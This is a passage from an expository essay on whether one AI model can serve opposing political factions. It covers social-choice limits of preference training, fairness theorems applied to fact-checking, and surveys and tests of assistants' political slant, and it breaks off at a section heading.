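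### What a theorem would have to assume

Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mission Impossible*, address acceptance more directly than Arrow did, because they ask which responses each group finds morally acceptable. They call a model universally aligned if it gives only responses that every group accepts. They assume that one group accepts some response that another rejects, exclude empty responses such as refusals, and conclude that universal alignment is impossible.

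This doesn't follow. Supporters of legal abortion might accept an essay arguing for their side that opponents reject, while both groups accept the balanced answer. The proof works only if no response is acceptable to both groups. Habib and colleagues in effect assume this when they describe the groups' moral frameworks as "irreconcilably disjoint". Given that assumption, the conclusion is true almost by definition.

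They also offer a version with scores. Each of *N* groups gives its favourite response 1 and every other response a low score, ε. A group is satisfied if its scores for the model's replies average at least τ. A model that picks at random among the groups' favourites averages ε + (1 − ε)/*N* with each group, which falls below τ when *N* exceeds (1 − ε)/(τ − ε). If ε is 0.1 and τ is 0.5, a model that does this for three groups satisfies none of them.

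It passes with two groups because each group's average is 0.55. So an assistant that argued for legal abortion half the time and against it the other half would count as aligned with both sides, though people who got an essay opposing their view would be unlikely to agree. The more serious problem is the assumption that every group gives a low score to everything except its favourite. This rules out answers that both sides score above 0.6, which Stray and colleagues found on every issue they tested.

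Three or more factions might have no acceptable answer in common even if every pair does. For example, one might accept only answers *x* and *y*, another only *y* and *z*, and a third only *z* and *x*. This can't happen in the simplest case, where the answers lie along a line and each faction accepts an unbroken stretch of it. If every pair shares an answer, the stretch that begins furthest to the right overlaps the one that ends furthest to the left, and every faction accepts the answers in that overlap.

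Even a valid theorem of this kind would rule out only a shared answer to one question. To rule out a shared assistant, it would also have to assume that the assistant can't acceptably decline the question, and that a faction would reject the whole assistant over one bad answer. Someone who regards abortion as killing might well reject it over one answer, but someone who cares mainly about taxes probably wouldn't.

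## What training on ratings does when raters are divided

The usual form of preference training amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, though developers didn't intend this. When raters disagree about abortion, the rule can favour either a balanced answer or an essay that takes the larger faction's side, depending on how consistently raters choose.

### How a reward model learns from choices

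The reward model learns from raters' choices between pairs of answers and gives each answer *x* a score *r*(*x*), its reward. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two rewards into a predicted probability that a rater will pick *x* over *y*:

*P*(*x* over *y*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*x*)))

If two answers have equal rewards, the reward model predicts that raters will split evenly between them. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, the model predicts that 73% of raters will pick it, and if it is higher by 2, 88%.

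Fitting means finding the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable. The developer starts with arbitrary rewards, then raises the reward of any answer that wins more often than the formula predicts and lowers the reward of any that wins less often. The developer stops when every answer's predicted wins match its actual wins.

Training gives each answer a single reward, regardless of who rated it. If supporters of legal abortion usually pick one essay and opponents usually pick another, training treats all the choices as if one inconsistent person had made them. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls this imaginary person a "mythical user".

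*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the fitted rewards rank answers by their Borda count, which is the share of comparisons an answer wins, averaged over all its rivals. When fitting stops, each answer's predicted wins match its actual wins. An answer with a higher reward has a better predicted chance against every rival, so it has more predicted wins and therefore more actual wins. The proof assumes unlimited data, raters who compare every pair equally often, and a model that can give any answer any reward.

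When developers train the assistant on these rewards, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Without the penalty, a fully trained assistant would always give the answer with the highest reward, even if another answer scored almost as high.

### An example with a 60/40 split

Suppose 60% of raters support legal abortion and 40% oppose it. The assistant can write an essay for either side or a balanced answer. Each rater values their own side's essay at 1, the balanced answer at 0.8 and the other side's essay at 0. The balanced answer has the highest average value, 0.8, compared with 0.6 for the supporters' essay and 0.4 for the opponents' essay.

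Suppose also that each rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with her own values, multiplied by a scale, in place of the rewards. A larger scale means more consistent choices. At scale 1, choices are noisy. A supporter values her side's essay 0.2 above the balanced answer and picks it 55% of the time. An opponent values the same essay 0.8 below the balanced answer and picks it 31% of the time. The essay therefore wins 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.31 = 0.454 of these comparisons. At scale 10, the gaps become 2 and 8, so a supporter picks the essay 88% of the time and an opponent almost never does. The essay then wins about 0.6 × 0.88 = 0.53 of the comparisons.

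| | Scale 1 | Scale 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters' essay beats balanced answer | 45.4% | 52.9% |
| Supporters' essay beats opponents' essay | 54.6% | 60.0% |
| Balanced answer beats opponents' essay | 59.4% | 64.7% |
| Borda count of supporters' essay | 50.0% | 56.4% |
| Borda count of balanced answer | 57.0% | 55.9% |
| Borda count of opponents' essay | 43.0% | 37.6% |

The balanced answer comes first at scale 1. At scale 10 the supporters' essay narrowly wins, although nobody's values have changed.

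The result changes because the more consistently people choose, the less their choices show about how strongly they feel. The opponent's preference is four times as strong as the supporter's. At scale 1, her choices are 19 percentage points from an even split and the supporter's are 5. At scale 10 the figures are 50 and 38, so the strong preference and the mild one look much the same. People probably choose quite consistently between essays on abortion, which makes scale 10 the more realistic case. Hiring more careful raters would make the problem worse, because their choices would be more consistent still.

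Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking of answers by average value from comparisons like these, however many it has. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would slightly rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less, and poorer students lose information they badly need. The learned ranking does match the average values if differences between raters are like random noise, independent from one answer to the next and similar in size. Differences between factions aren't independent in this way, because the people who dislike one side's essay are the same people who like the other's.

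### How much value training can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion, the best achievable average value divided by the average value the trained model delivers. An assistant that always gave the supporters' essay would have a distortion of 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33.

Their theorems concern the worst case. They assume that values lie between 0 and 1 and that all raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the same scale, β. If each rater makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

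(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)),

which is about 1.08 at scale 1 and 5 at scale 10.

The proof uses a case in which every comparison splits evenly. At scale 10, suppose about 5% of raters value one answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values that answer at 0 and all the others at 0.01. The few strong preferences offset the many weak ones, so no method can identify that one answer from the raters' choices, even though its average value is five times that of any other.

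Even without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, ordinary preference training has a worst-case distortion of at least about β when β is large, which is twice this minimum. With the penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. This can happen when raters mostly compare answers with one that the assistant can hardly ever give because of the penalty. The rewards then reflect how the other answers did against that one, which can be a poor guide to how they compare with each other.

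These theorems are about averages, and a high average doesn't guarantee acceptance. If supporters were 90% of raters, their essay would average 0.9 and the balanced answer 0.8. A method with no distortion would choose the essay, which the other 10% value at 0.

### What a reward model can represent

Real reward models compute rewards from an answer's features, so they can't assign every answer an arbitrary reward. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied models that score an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features, with weights learned from raters' choices. They proved that the usual way of fitting these models can violate two basic conditions. Pareto optimality, like Arrow's weak Pareto condition, requires the model to respect unanimous preferences. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's choices on all pairs form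 a ranking the model can express, the model produces that ranking.

Their counterexample can be adapted to abortion. Suppose a model's only inputs are how far an answer favours legal abortion and how clear it is. The first answer scores 2 for favour and 1 for clarity, the second scores 1 and 1, and the third scores 0 and 0. Sixty percent of raters rank them in that order and 40% in the reverse order. The best fit puts the second answer's reward halfway between the other two. The first two answers differ by one point of favour, and the last two differ by one point of favour and one of clarity, so the two gaps in reward can be equal only if the model gives clarity no weight.

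The example can be extended with a near copy of each answer, where the third answer's copy is slightly clearer and slightly less favourable to legal abortion. Every rater might prefer that copy to the original, but the model gives it a lower reward.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves that Pareto optimality can fail even when the reward is a more flexible function, either a polynomial of any fixed degree or a simple neural network of fixed size with limits on its weights. It also proves that Pareto optimality holds for weighted sums, but only with idealised data, in which the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly and all the differences are equally large. Majority consistency can fail even with such data.

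Hollender and Kraiczy treat written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, as the raters. These principles can realistically all favor the same answer, so it is alarming that another answer could get a higher reward despite being less helpful and more toxic. Large groups of people from opposing factions rarely agree unanimously, so this failure probably matters less for them.

Representing answers in more detail can also make disagreements harder for a reward model to fit. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's error into the information lost by treating different answers alike and the contradictions that can't fit on a single scale. Distinguishing "fetus" from "unborn child", for example, lets a model capture disagreement over those words but leaves it with more disagreements to reconcile. In experiments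 that included ratings of jokes and sushi, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both conditions. The rule looks at the answers the model can rank first and picks the one that wins the most majority contests. It then fills second place in the same way, and so on, and it never contradicts a unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a practical algorithm that violates the two conditions less often than ordinary fitting does.

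However, neither condition protects a minority. In the 60/40 example, a majority prefers the supporters' essay to each of the other answers. If raters report their true rankings, a model that satisfies majority consistency must rank that essay first, even when ordinary training on noisy choices would pick the balanced answer.

### How common cycles are

Majority preferences that form a cycle, like those of Ann, Ben and Carol in the voting example, are another obstacle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can agree with the majority on every pair of answers only if there is no such cycle. With three answers, about 6% of the possible ways to divide raters among the six rankings produce a cycle. As the number of answers grows, the chance of a cycle among some of them approaches 100%.

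That last result assumes that each rater independently draws a random ranking, with some answers more likely to rank high but none overwhelmingly so. This assumption fits political factions badly, because their members tend to rank answers alike. The 60/40 example has no cycle, since its answers lie on a line from one essay to the other. Liu and colleagues' theorem probably applies better to long lists of similar answers, where a cycle may do little harm because people would be content with any of them.

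### Letting chance decide

One way to handle a cycle is to choose an answer at random. The odds can come from a game in which two players each pick an answer, possibly at random, and each scores the share of raters who prefer her answer to the other player's. A maximal lottery is a set of odds that at least breaks even, on average, against anything the other player does. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) works through a cycle like Ann, Ben and Carol's, for which the maximal lottery gives each option a one-third chance.

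*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes this rule for training language models. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that Nash learning already implements it. In Nash learning, two versions of a model compete to write the answers that raters prefer, and the goal is a version that no rival can beat.

Nash learning doesn't need to fit everyone's choices onto one scale, so cycles cause no contradiction. Adding near copies of one answer doesn't change the odds of unrelated answers. Gölz and colleagues also proved that the method achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion, with or without the penalty for moving away from the starting model. At scale 10, though, that guarantees only a fifth of the best achievable average.

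Liu and colleagues proved that, ties aside, Nash learning mixes answers only when no single answer beats all the others. In the 60/40 example, one answer always does, so Nash learning always gives the balanced answer at scale 1 and the supporters' essay at scale 10, as fully optimised ordinary training would.

Nash learning can also produce a less acceptable assistant than ordinary training does. In an example adapted from one by Liu and colleagues, 60% of raters rank an essay for their side first, a balanced answer second and a refusal last. The other 40% rank the balanced answer first, the refusal second and the essay last. The balanced answer is preferred by 40% of raters to the essay and by all of them to the refusal, so its Borda count, the average of the two, is 70%. The essay is preferred by 60% to each alternative, so its Borda count is 60%. Ordinary training picks the balanced answer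 because it has the higher Borda count, while Nash learning picks the essay because a majority prefers it to each alternative.

A lottery between partisan answers is not much of a compromise either. Suppose the two factions are equal in size, the only possible answers are one partisan essay for each side, and each person values their own side's essay at 1 and the other's at 0. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that every fixed lottery then has an average value of 1/2. A balanced answer that both sides valued at 0.8 would be better for each of them than an even lottery, which is worth 1/2 to each.

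Brodkey and colleagues propose using what the assistant knows about its users. If it can tell which group someone belongs to, it can give each side its own essay and raise the average to 1. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, their method reduced distortion in the worst-served group to 1.08, from 1.28 under Nash learning. That seems a sensible way to recommend coffee, but on abortion it would effectively give each faction a separate assistant.

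*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) presents algorithms that search directly for a lottery everyone accepts, and either find one or prove that none exists. Each person or group with a stake in a system has a minimum standard and says only yes or no to a proposed lottery. With only the two essays, a lottery's average values to the two sides always add up to 1. If both sides require at least 0.5, only an even lottery is acceptable to both, and if both require at least 0.6, no lottery is.

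This approach assumes that people judge an assistant by how likely it is to give each possible reply. A regulator that approves a system before release might do so, but a user sees one reply at a time. Choosing replies by lottery can preserve a minority's view across a million conversations and still leave it out of a particular user's conversation.

### Raters who misreport

Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count, like most voting rules, gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the 60/40 example at scale 10, the supporters' essay comes out narrowly ahead when everyone chooses honestly. Opponents can do better by always choosing the balanced answer over their own essay, which raises the balanced answer's Borda count from 56% to 74%. The balanced answer then wins, and opponents get an answer they value at 0.8 instead of one they value at 0.

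Supporters who expect this can respond by always choosing the opponents' essay over the balanced answer. The balanced answer then falls to 44%, and the supporters' essay wins again. But if opponents rated honestly, this tactic raises the opponents' essay to 68%, and supporters have helped train the assistant to argue against their own side.

The effects may also spread beyond the answers people rated, because a reward model scores new answers by their resemblance to the rated ones. For example, a campaign to misreport preferences about abortion might change what the assistant writes about contraception.

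A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* shows that every such method is equivalent to offering each rater a menu of possible model behaviours that her report can't enlarge, then delivering her favourite. One example is random dictatorship, which picks a rater at random and gives the answer she likes best, so lying could only hurt her. In the 60/40 example, it gives the supporters' essay 60% of the time and the opponents' essay 40% of the time, for an average value of 0.52. It never gives the balanced answer, which is worth 0.8 to everybody, because that answer is nobody's favourite.

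Kleine Buening and colleagues describe their Median-of-MLEs method as approximately strategyproof. It takes medians of models fitted to raters' choices, which limits the influence of raters who exaggerate. But like the median voter's choice in Black's theorem, the result may leave the smaller faction with nothing it likes.

A third method is to hold a separate vote on each choice between two replies. Each vote records only which reply a rater prefers, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. A simple majority would again let supporters win every time, but a developer could set a higher threshold and keep the balanced answer unless 75% of raters preferred a particular essay to it. That would protect the 40% in this example without giving anyone a reason to lie in that vote. The developer would still have to choose the default answer and the threshold, and a faction with more than 75% of the raters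 could still impose its essay.

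## Whether fairness theorems rule out a shared assistant

An assistant checking a factual claim doesn't have to weigh anyone's preferences, because the claim is either true or false. But it will still make mistakes, and factions can argue over whose claims it gets wrong. Two theorems, both prompted by an argument about American courts, show that a system that makes mistakes usually can't satisfy every reasonable measure of fairness at once.

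### The argument over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who had not reoffended, COMPAS had labeled black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that the high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups, since about the same share of black and white defendants who received it reoffended.

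Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that if two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool whose labels are equally reliable for both can't also make both kinds of error equally often. Four quantities matter for each group:

- *p*, the base rate: the share of the group who reoffend
- FPR, the false positive rate: the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high-risk
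- FNR, the false negative rate: the share of reoffenders whom it labels low-risk
- PPV, the positive predictive value: the share of high-risk labels that turn out to be right

They always satisfy the identity

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

This follows from counting who gets the label. A share *p*(1 − FNR) of the group gets it correctly and a share (1 − *p*)FPR gets it wrongly, and the ratio of wrong labels to right ones must be (1 − PPV)/PPV.

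In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the tool's high-risk labels are equally reliable for both groups and it misses the same share of reoffenders in each, its false positive rate must be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. ProPublica's numbers on false positives and Northpointe's numbers on reliability were both correct.

### Flagging false claims

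Suppose an assistant checks 1,000 claims from each of two factions, A and B, and B makes twice as many false claims as A. The assistant flags 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones, whichever faction made them.

| | Faction A | Faction B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 200 | 400 |
| False claims flagged | 160 | 320 |
| True claims flagged | 80 | 60 |
| Share of all claims flagged | 24% | 38% |
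| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 84% |

Faction B can complain that the assistant flags 38% of its claims but only 24% of Faction A's. Faction A can complain that a third of the flags on its claims are wrong, compared with 16% of those on Faction B's, and that the assistant missed 80 of Faction B's false claims but only 40 of Faction A's. All these complaints are accurate, even though the assistant applied the same standard to both factions.

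The developer could make the flags equally reliable instead. If flags are right 80% of the time for both factions, and the assistant still catches 80% of false claims, Chouldechova's identity gives false positive rates of 5% for Faction A and 13% for Faction B. A true claim from Faction B is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one from Faction A.

The developer could also flag the same share of each faction's claims. It might drop some of Faction B's flags at random to reach 24%, but the assistant would then catch only about half of that faction's false claims. Facebook's policy team wanted something similar, according to *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021). The team took fairness to mean that misinformation detectors shouldn't affect conservatives more than liberals. A former researcher told Hao that the team once blocked a detector that had noticeably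 reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns, and that a version altered to suit the team would have done nothing about the problem.

Which measure matters more to a user depends partly on whether she is making a claim or reading one. Someone who makes a true claim cares about the false positive rate, because it is the chance that the assistant will flag her claim, while someone who reads a flag on another person's claim cares about reliability, because she has to decide whether to believe the flag. Most users are in both positions at different times.

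### Probabilities instead of flags

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for systems that give probabilities. For an assistant that estimates how likely each claim is to be false, their three conditions would be:

- Calibration within groups: of each faction's claims that get a score of 30%, 30% are false, and likewise for every other score.
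- Balance for the positive class: false claims get the same average score whichever faction made them.
- Balance for the negative class: true claims get the same average score whichever faction made them.

Suppose that, for both factions, true claims have an average score of *x* and false claims have an average score of *y*. Calibration makes a faction's overall average score equal to its share of false claims, *p*. So (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, or (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*(1 − *y*). This gives 1 − *y* = 4*x* for Faction A, where *p* is 0.2, and 1 − *y* = 1.5*x* for Faction B, where *p* is 0.4. Both equations hold only if *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, meaning the assistant is always certain and always right.

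The only other exception is when both factions make false claims at the same rate. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only when one of these two exceptions nearly holds. Their result applies to human judges as much as to software, so replacing the assistant with a panel of fact-checkers wouldn't avoid the problem.

The theorems constrain flags less than they constrain probabilities. If an assistant never flags a true claim, its flags are always right and its false positive rate is zero for both factions, even if it misses many false claims. A cautious assistant can get fairly close to this. If it catches only half of false claims but wrongly flags just 1% of true ones, its flags are right 93% of the time for Faction A and 97% for Faction B, a much smaller gap than the one between 67% and 84%. The unfairness shifts to the claims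 it doesn't flag, of which 11% are false for Faction A and 25% for Faction B. That may be easier to accept, provided users don't take the absence of a flag as an endorsement.

Neither theorem includes acceptance among its conditions. Football fans mostly put up with a referee who penalises one team more often if they can see that that team commits more fouls. A faction could likewise accept an assistant that flags its claims more often, but only if its members believe they make more false claims than their opponents, and few factions believe that about themselves.

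### Suspensions on Twitter

Mohsen Mosleh and four colleagues studied a real case of unequal enforcement in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Nature, 2024). They sampled 9,000 Twitter accounts that had shared election hashtags in October 2020, half for Donald Trump and half for Joe Biden (MIT Sloan, *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, 2024). By the following July, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump accounts and 4.5% of the Biden accounts.

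The Trump accounts had also shared more links to unreliable news sites. Because many conservatives think fact-checkers lean left, the researchers used several sets of judges. Eight professional fact-checkers rated 60 news sites, and so did politically balanced groups of ordinary people. Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* reports that there were 970 of these lay raters and that the researchers also tried using only the Republicans' ratings. The Trump accounts had shared more links to unreliable sites under every set of ratings. The median Trump account had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median Biden account, according to the balanced groups' ratings. The lay raters gave the New York Post, a conservative outlet, a relatively high rating, so they weren't simply marking down conservative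 outlets.

Mosleh and colleagues concluded that even under neutral rules, "political asymmetries in enforcement should be expected", as quoted by Iyer (2024) in *New Studies Shed Light on Misinformation, News Consumption, and Content Moderation*. This doesn't show that Twitter's rules were neutral, because the researchers didn't know why Twitter suspended each account. As with the gap between 24% and 38% in the flagging example, we can't infer error rates from a gap in suspensions alone. The researchers also judged whole news sites, not individual claims, and warned that the pattern might differ at other times and among people who post less.

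Two of the researchers later answered some of these doubts with data from Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users write corrections to posts. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found 19,569 notes that passed this test on posts by users whose politics they could infer. About 70% were on posts by Republicans, although Democrats still posted more on X overall. Raters also approved 10.4% of the notes proposed on Republicans' posts, compared with 6.8% on Democrats'. If approval is a sign that a note is right, those proposed on Republicans' posts were more reliable, as flags on Faction B were in the example.

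This is stronger evidence than the ratings of news sites, because the notes are about particular posts and both sides have to agree. It still doesn't give anyone's error rate, because nobody checked all the posts without notes.

### Who decides what is false

The fairness theorems assume that every claim has a correct label and that everyone can in principle learn it. Political factions often dispute these labels. Suppose Faction B thinks that 100 of its 400 claims labeled false are true, and the assistant flagged 80 of those 100. By Faction B's count, the assistant wrongly flagged 140 of its 700 true claims, or 20%, and only 63% of the flags were right. The assistant looks biased on both measures, and the developer can't resolve the dispute by recalculating the rates because the two sides disagree about which claims are true.

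*Contesting Authority to Adjudicate Misinformation* (2025) interprets the dispute over misinformation as a struggle over who has the authority to identify it. One group is made up of officials, academics and other credentialed experts. Challengers, mostly on the political right, reject the experts' authority and think ordinary people can judge for themselves. A third group belongs to the same institutions as the experts but doubts their methods and worries about their power. Even experts can find misinformation hard to define. Douek (2025), in *The Politics and Perverse Effects of the Fight Against Online Medical Misinformation*, argues that this is partly why social media companies' handling of medical claims became so political during the pandemic.

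The public may be less divided than its politicians. David Rand, who co-wrote both studies of X, told MIT Sloan that people across the political spectrum consider relying on experts the most legitimate way to moderate content. But people can support using experts in general and still reject their verdict on a particular claim.

AI fact-checkers have the same problem. *@Grok Is This True?* analysed about 1.7 million requests for fact-checks that X users sent to Grok and Perplexity in 2025. Both chatbots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. On posts that both checked, they agreed only 53% of the time, and in 14% of cases one rated the post true and the other rated it false. Human fact-checkers agreed 64% of the time in a sample of 100 posts. An assistant's measured error rates could therefore be quite different depending on which fact-checker supplied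 the labels.

Some claims don't have a yes-or-no label. In *Fact-check?* (2026), 20% of Grok's verdicts on 24,439 posts were mixed. The developer could leave such claims out when it measures fairness, but that could favour one side if one faction makes more of them.

### Where the theorems apply

The theorems cover fact-checking whenever people can agree on what is true. They also cover refusals, because an assistant that refuses harmful requests is predicting which ones are harmful. For example, a developer might tell its assistant not to write threats against election officials. If one faction asks for more threats than another, an assistant that sometimes mistakes an angry letter for a threat can't give both factions equal error rates and equally reliable refusals. A request counts as harmful here if the developer's policy forbids it, so a faction can also dispute the policy. The theorems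 also cover ranking news sources if the assistant scores each site by how likely its reports are to be accurate.

Some unequal results in these areas are avoidable. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) tested language models with loaded questions about German politics. A GPT model rejected misinformation linked to the far-right party AfD more strongly than misinformation linked to other parties, even on subjects where it had little knowledge. Neither theorem explains this, because both allow a system to catch the same share of each party's false claims. Given the theorems, a developer can't be expected to meet every fairness measure at once, but it still has to choose one and meet it.

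The fairness theorems don't apply to the question of whether abortion should be legal. An answer can't be a false positive if there is no correct label to compare it with. A balanced answer also doesn't classify people's claims, although it can get medical facts wrong. The theorems therefore can't rule out both factions accepting the same answer to a question about values.

### Equality and overall cost

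*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves a bound for any loss that is never negative, so it can apply to open answers as well as predictions if we define loss as disapproval (1 minus the approval score). If two factions have equal loss, the average loss can't be lower than the lowest loss either faction could have had under a system designed to suit it.

In the earlier example, opponents of abortion never rate an answer above 0.4, so their disapproval is always at least 0.6. Equal disapproval would require supporters' disapproval to be at least 0.6 too, even if they would have rated some other answer 0.9. Requiring equality would therefore make supporters less satisfied without making opponents any happier.

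Than concludes that any decision rule is "either bad or unfair", but the rule need not be very bad. If each faction would give its favourite answer 0.9, the bound requires an average disapproval of only 0.1, which wouldn't prevent acceptance. Than also argues that learning from limited data causes inequality even when a perfect rule exists, but the proof shows only that the expected ratio between two groups' costs can be forced to be at least 1/4. A perfectly equal system has a ratio of 1, which satisfies this bound, so the proof doesn't establish that inequality is unavoidable.

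### Conflicts between standards of neutrality

*Embracing Contradiction* compares neutrality to fairness because each has several definitions that can't all be satisfied at once. Its example is Rawls's philosophical argument about how institutions influence people, which holds that neutrality of procedure, neutrality of aim and neutrality of effect are incompatible. Developers and their critics mostly use three standards: equal treatment of requests, space in proportion to evidence, and equal approval. No theorem like those about fairness seems to exist for these three, but some conflicts between them are easy to prove.

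An assistant can't both treat two sides equally and represent them in proportion to the evidence when the evidence is uneven. If 90% of the evidence supports one side, a proportional answer gives that side 90% of the space and an equal one gives it 50%. The same conflict can arise in tests that compare replies to opposing requests. *Clash of Languages* (2026) follows Anthropic's method, in which a model rates how much each reply hedges, such as with caveats or opposing arguments. If one user requests an essay arguing that vaccines cause autism and another requests the opposite, an honest assistant should add more caveats to the first essay. The test would record that as a gap between the two sides.

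A developer can avoid the conflict by defining equal treatment as applying the same standard of evidence to everyone. But then it can't treat every difference in how much the assistant hedges as a sign of bias, and must judge whether the evidence justifies each one. The conflict doesn't arise on pure questions of values, because no body of evidence separates the positions.

Equal approval can also conflict with evidence. The earlier climate example proves this, because the only answer both sides rated equally was "scientists are divided", which is false. One invented example can't show how often this happens, and neither can the survey by Stray and colleagues, which left out purely factual questions.

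Whether equal treatment leads to equal approval depends on how people react. One side might rate a balanced answer lower because it distrusts AI or thinks the assistant chose weak arguments for its case. Stray and colleagues expected this could happen, but the two sides' approval of balanced answers differed by less than 5% on average. Equal treatment and equal approval therefore mostly required the same kind of answer, at least on those 20 American issues.

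Rozado's combination of accuracy on facts and neutrality between values would avoid the conflicts that are easiest to prove. Questions that mix facts and values, such as whether a carbon tax is worth its cost, are harder because factions may disagree about which parts are factual.

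## How slanted current assistants appear

Americans who judged leading assistants' political answers in 2025 thought most of the assistants leaned left, and many Democrats agreed. Developers' own tests find very little bias. Grok did well on one of those tests, yet the public judged a Grok model the most slanted of all. Much of the disagreement arises because the tests differ in what an assistant has to write and who judges the result.

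### What Americans saw

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall ran the largest survey of this kind and released the first results in May 2025. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 10,007 Americans made 180,126 judgements of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Each time, they compared two models' answers to the same question without knowing which models had written them.

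Pairing the answers makes it easier to rank the models fairly. Someone who suspects every chatbot of liberal bias will probably mark both answers down, so her suspicion has little effect on which one ranks higher. Her suspicion still affects how slanted the models look overall, so the Democrats' judgements are especially useful. A Republican who says an answer leans left may only mean that it is to the left of her own views, but a Democrat who says so is less likely to mean that.

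Democrats and Republicans both thought nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. One widely used model leaned left on 24 of 30 topics. People saw the most slant in OpenAI's models and the least in Google's Gemini models. Most topics were more about values than facts, so people were probably not just mistaking accurate information for bias.

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round that covered models released by late summer 2025. Respondents read an answer and said whether it was slanted and in which direction. On average, they rated every major model except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning. They rated Grok furthest left, despite Elon Musk's dislike of "woke" AI. Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats or independents did, but even Democrats saw it in three of the five models for which Hall reports results by party.

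Individual answers varied more than these averages suggest. On whether to abolish the death penalty, people thought an answer from Alibaba's Qwen leaned left, one from Gemini was neutral and one from Amazon's Nova leaned right. The rankings also change quickly. Grok replaced OpenAI's models as the most slanted within a few months.

### Asking for neutrality

Westwood and colleagues also told the models to be neutral. The models' answers became more ambivalent, and people judged them less slanted. Republicans' judgments changed the most, and Republicans also said they were somewhat more interested in using the models in future.

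This experiment comes closer than the rankings to measuring acceptance, because it measured people's willingness to use the models as well as how slanted they found them. But people may say they would use a model without changing their habits, and the increase in willingness was modest. The result also shows that developers can reduce some of the default slant with a sentence or two of instructions, without retraining the model.

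However, an ambivalent answer isn't always a good one. Someone who asks whether abortion should be legal might see no slant in a reply that hedges every claim and explains neither side's case properly, but still find it useless.

### Thirty-word answers

In June 2026 the Washington Post published a test that found a much stronger slant. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only the left-leaning argument on 80% of the questions and arguments from both sides on 16.7%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave only the left-leaning argument on 43.3%.

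But the Post had told the models to use no more than 30 words and to write at a ninth-grade level. Thirty words is about enough for one short sentence on each side of the abortion debate. A critic reran the test, got similar results with the Post's instructions, and then removed the restrictions in stages. The share of answers that gave only the left-leaning argument fell each time:

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
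|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

On the fringe questions, few people in a party held the view the Post had assigned to their side. One was whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, and the Post treated "yes" as the right-leaning answer. The critic kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. That seems fair, because an assistant that gives only the case against wars of conquest isn't siding with either party.

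The Post's instructions didn't mention politics, but removing them cut GPT-5.5's one-sided answers by more than half. Ordinary users rarely impose a 30-word limit, but a business might well ask for short, simple replies in a voice assistant or customer service app. Its assistant could then be more slanted than the one the developer tested.

However, the critic's results don't show that GPT-5.5 is even-handed, because an answer can mention both sides and still favour one. When the critic had newer models regrade the answers to the non-fringe questions, the models rated 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's as showing at least some preference for the left. GPT-5.5 usually presented both sides' cases, but it often gave the left's more weight.

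### Who the model thinks is asking

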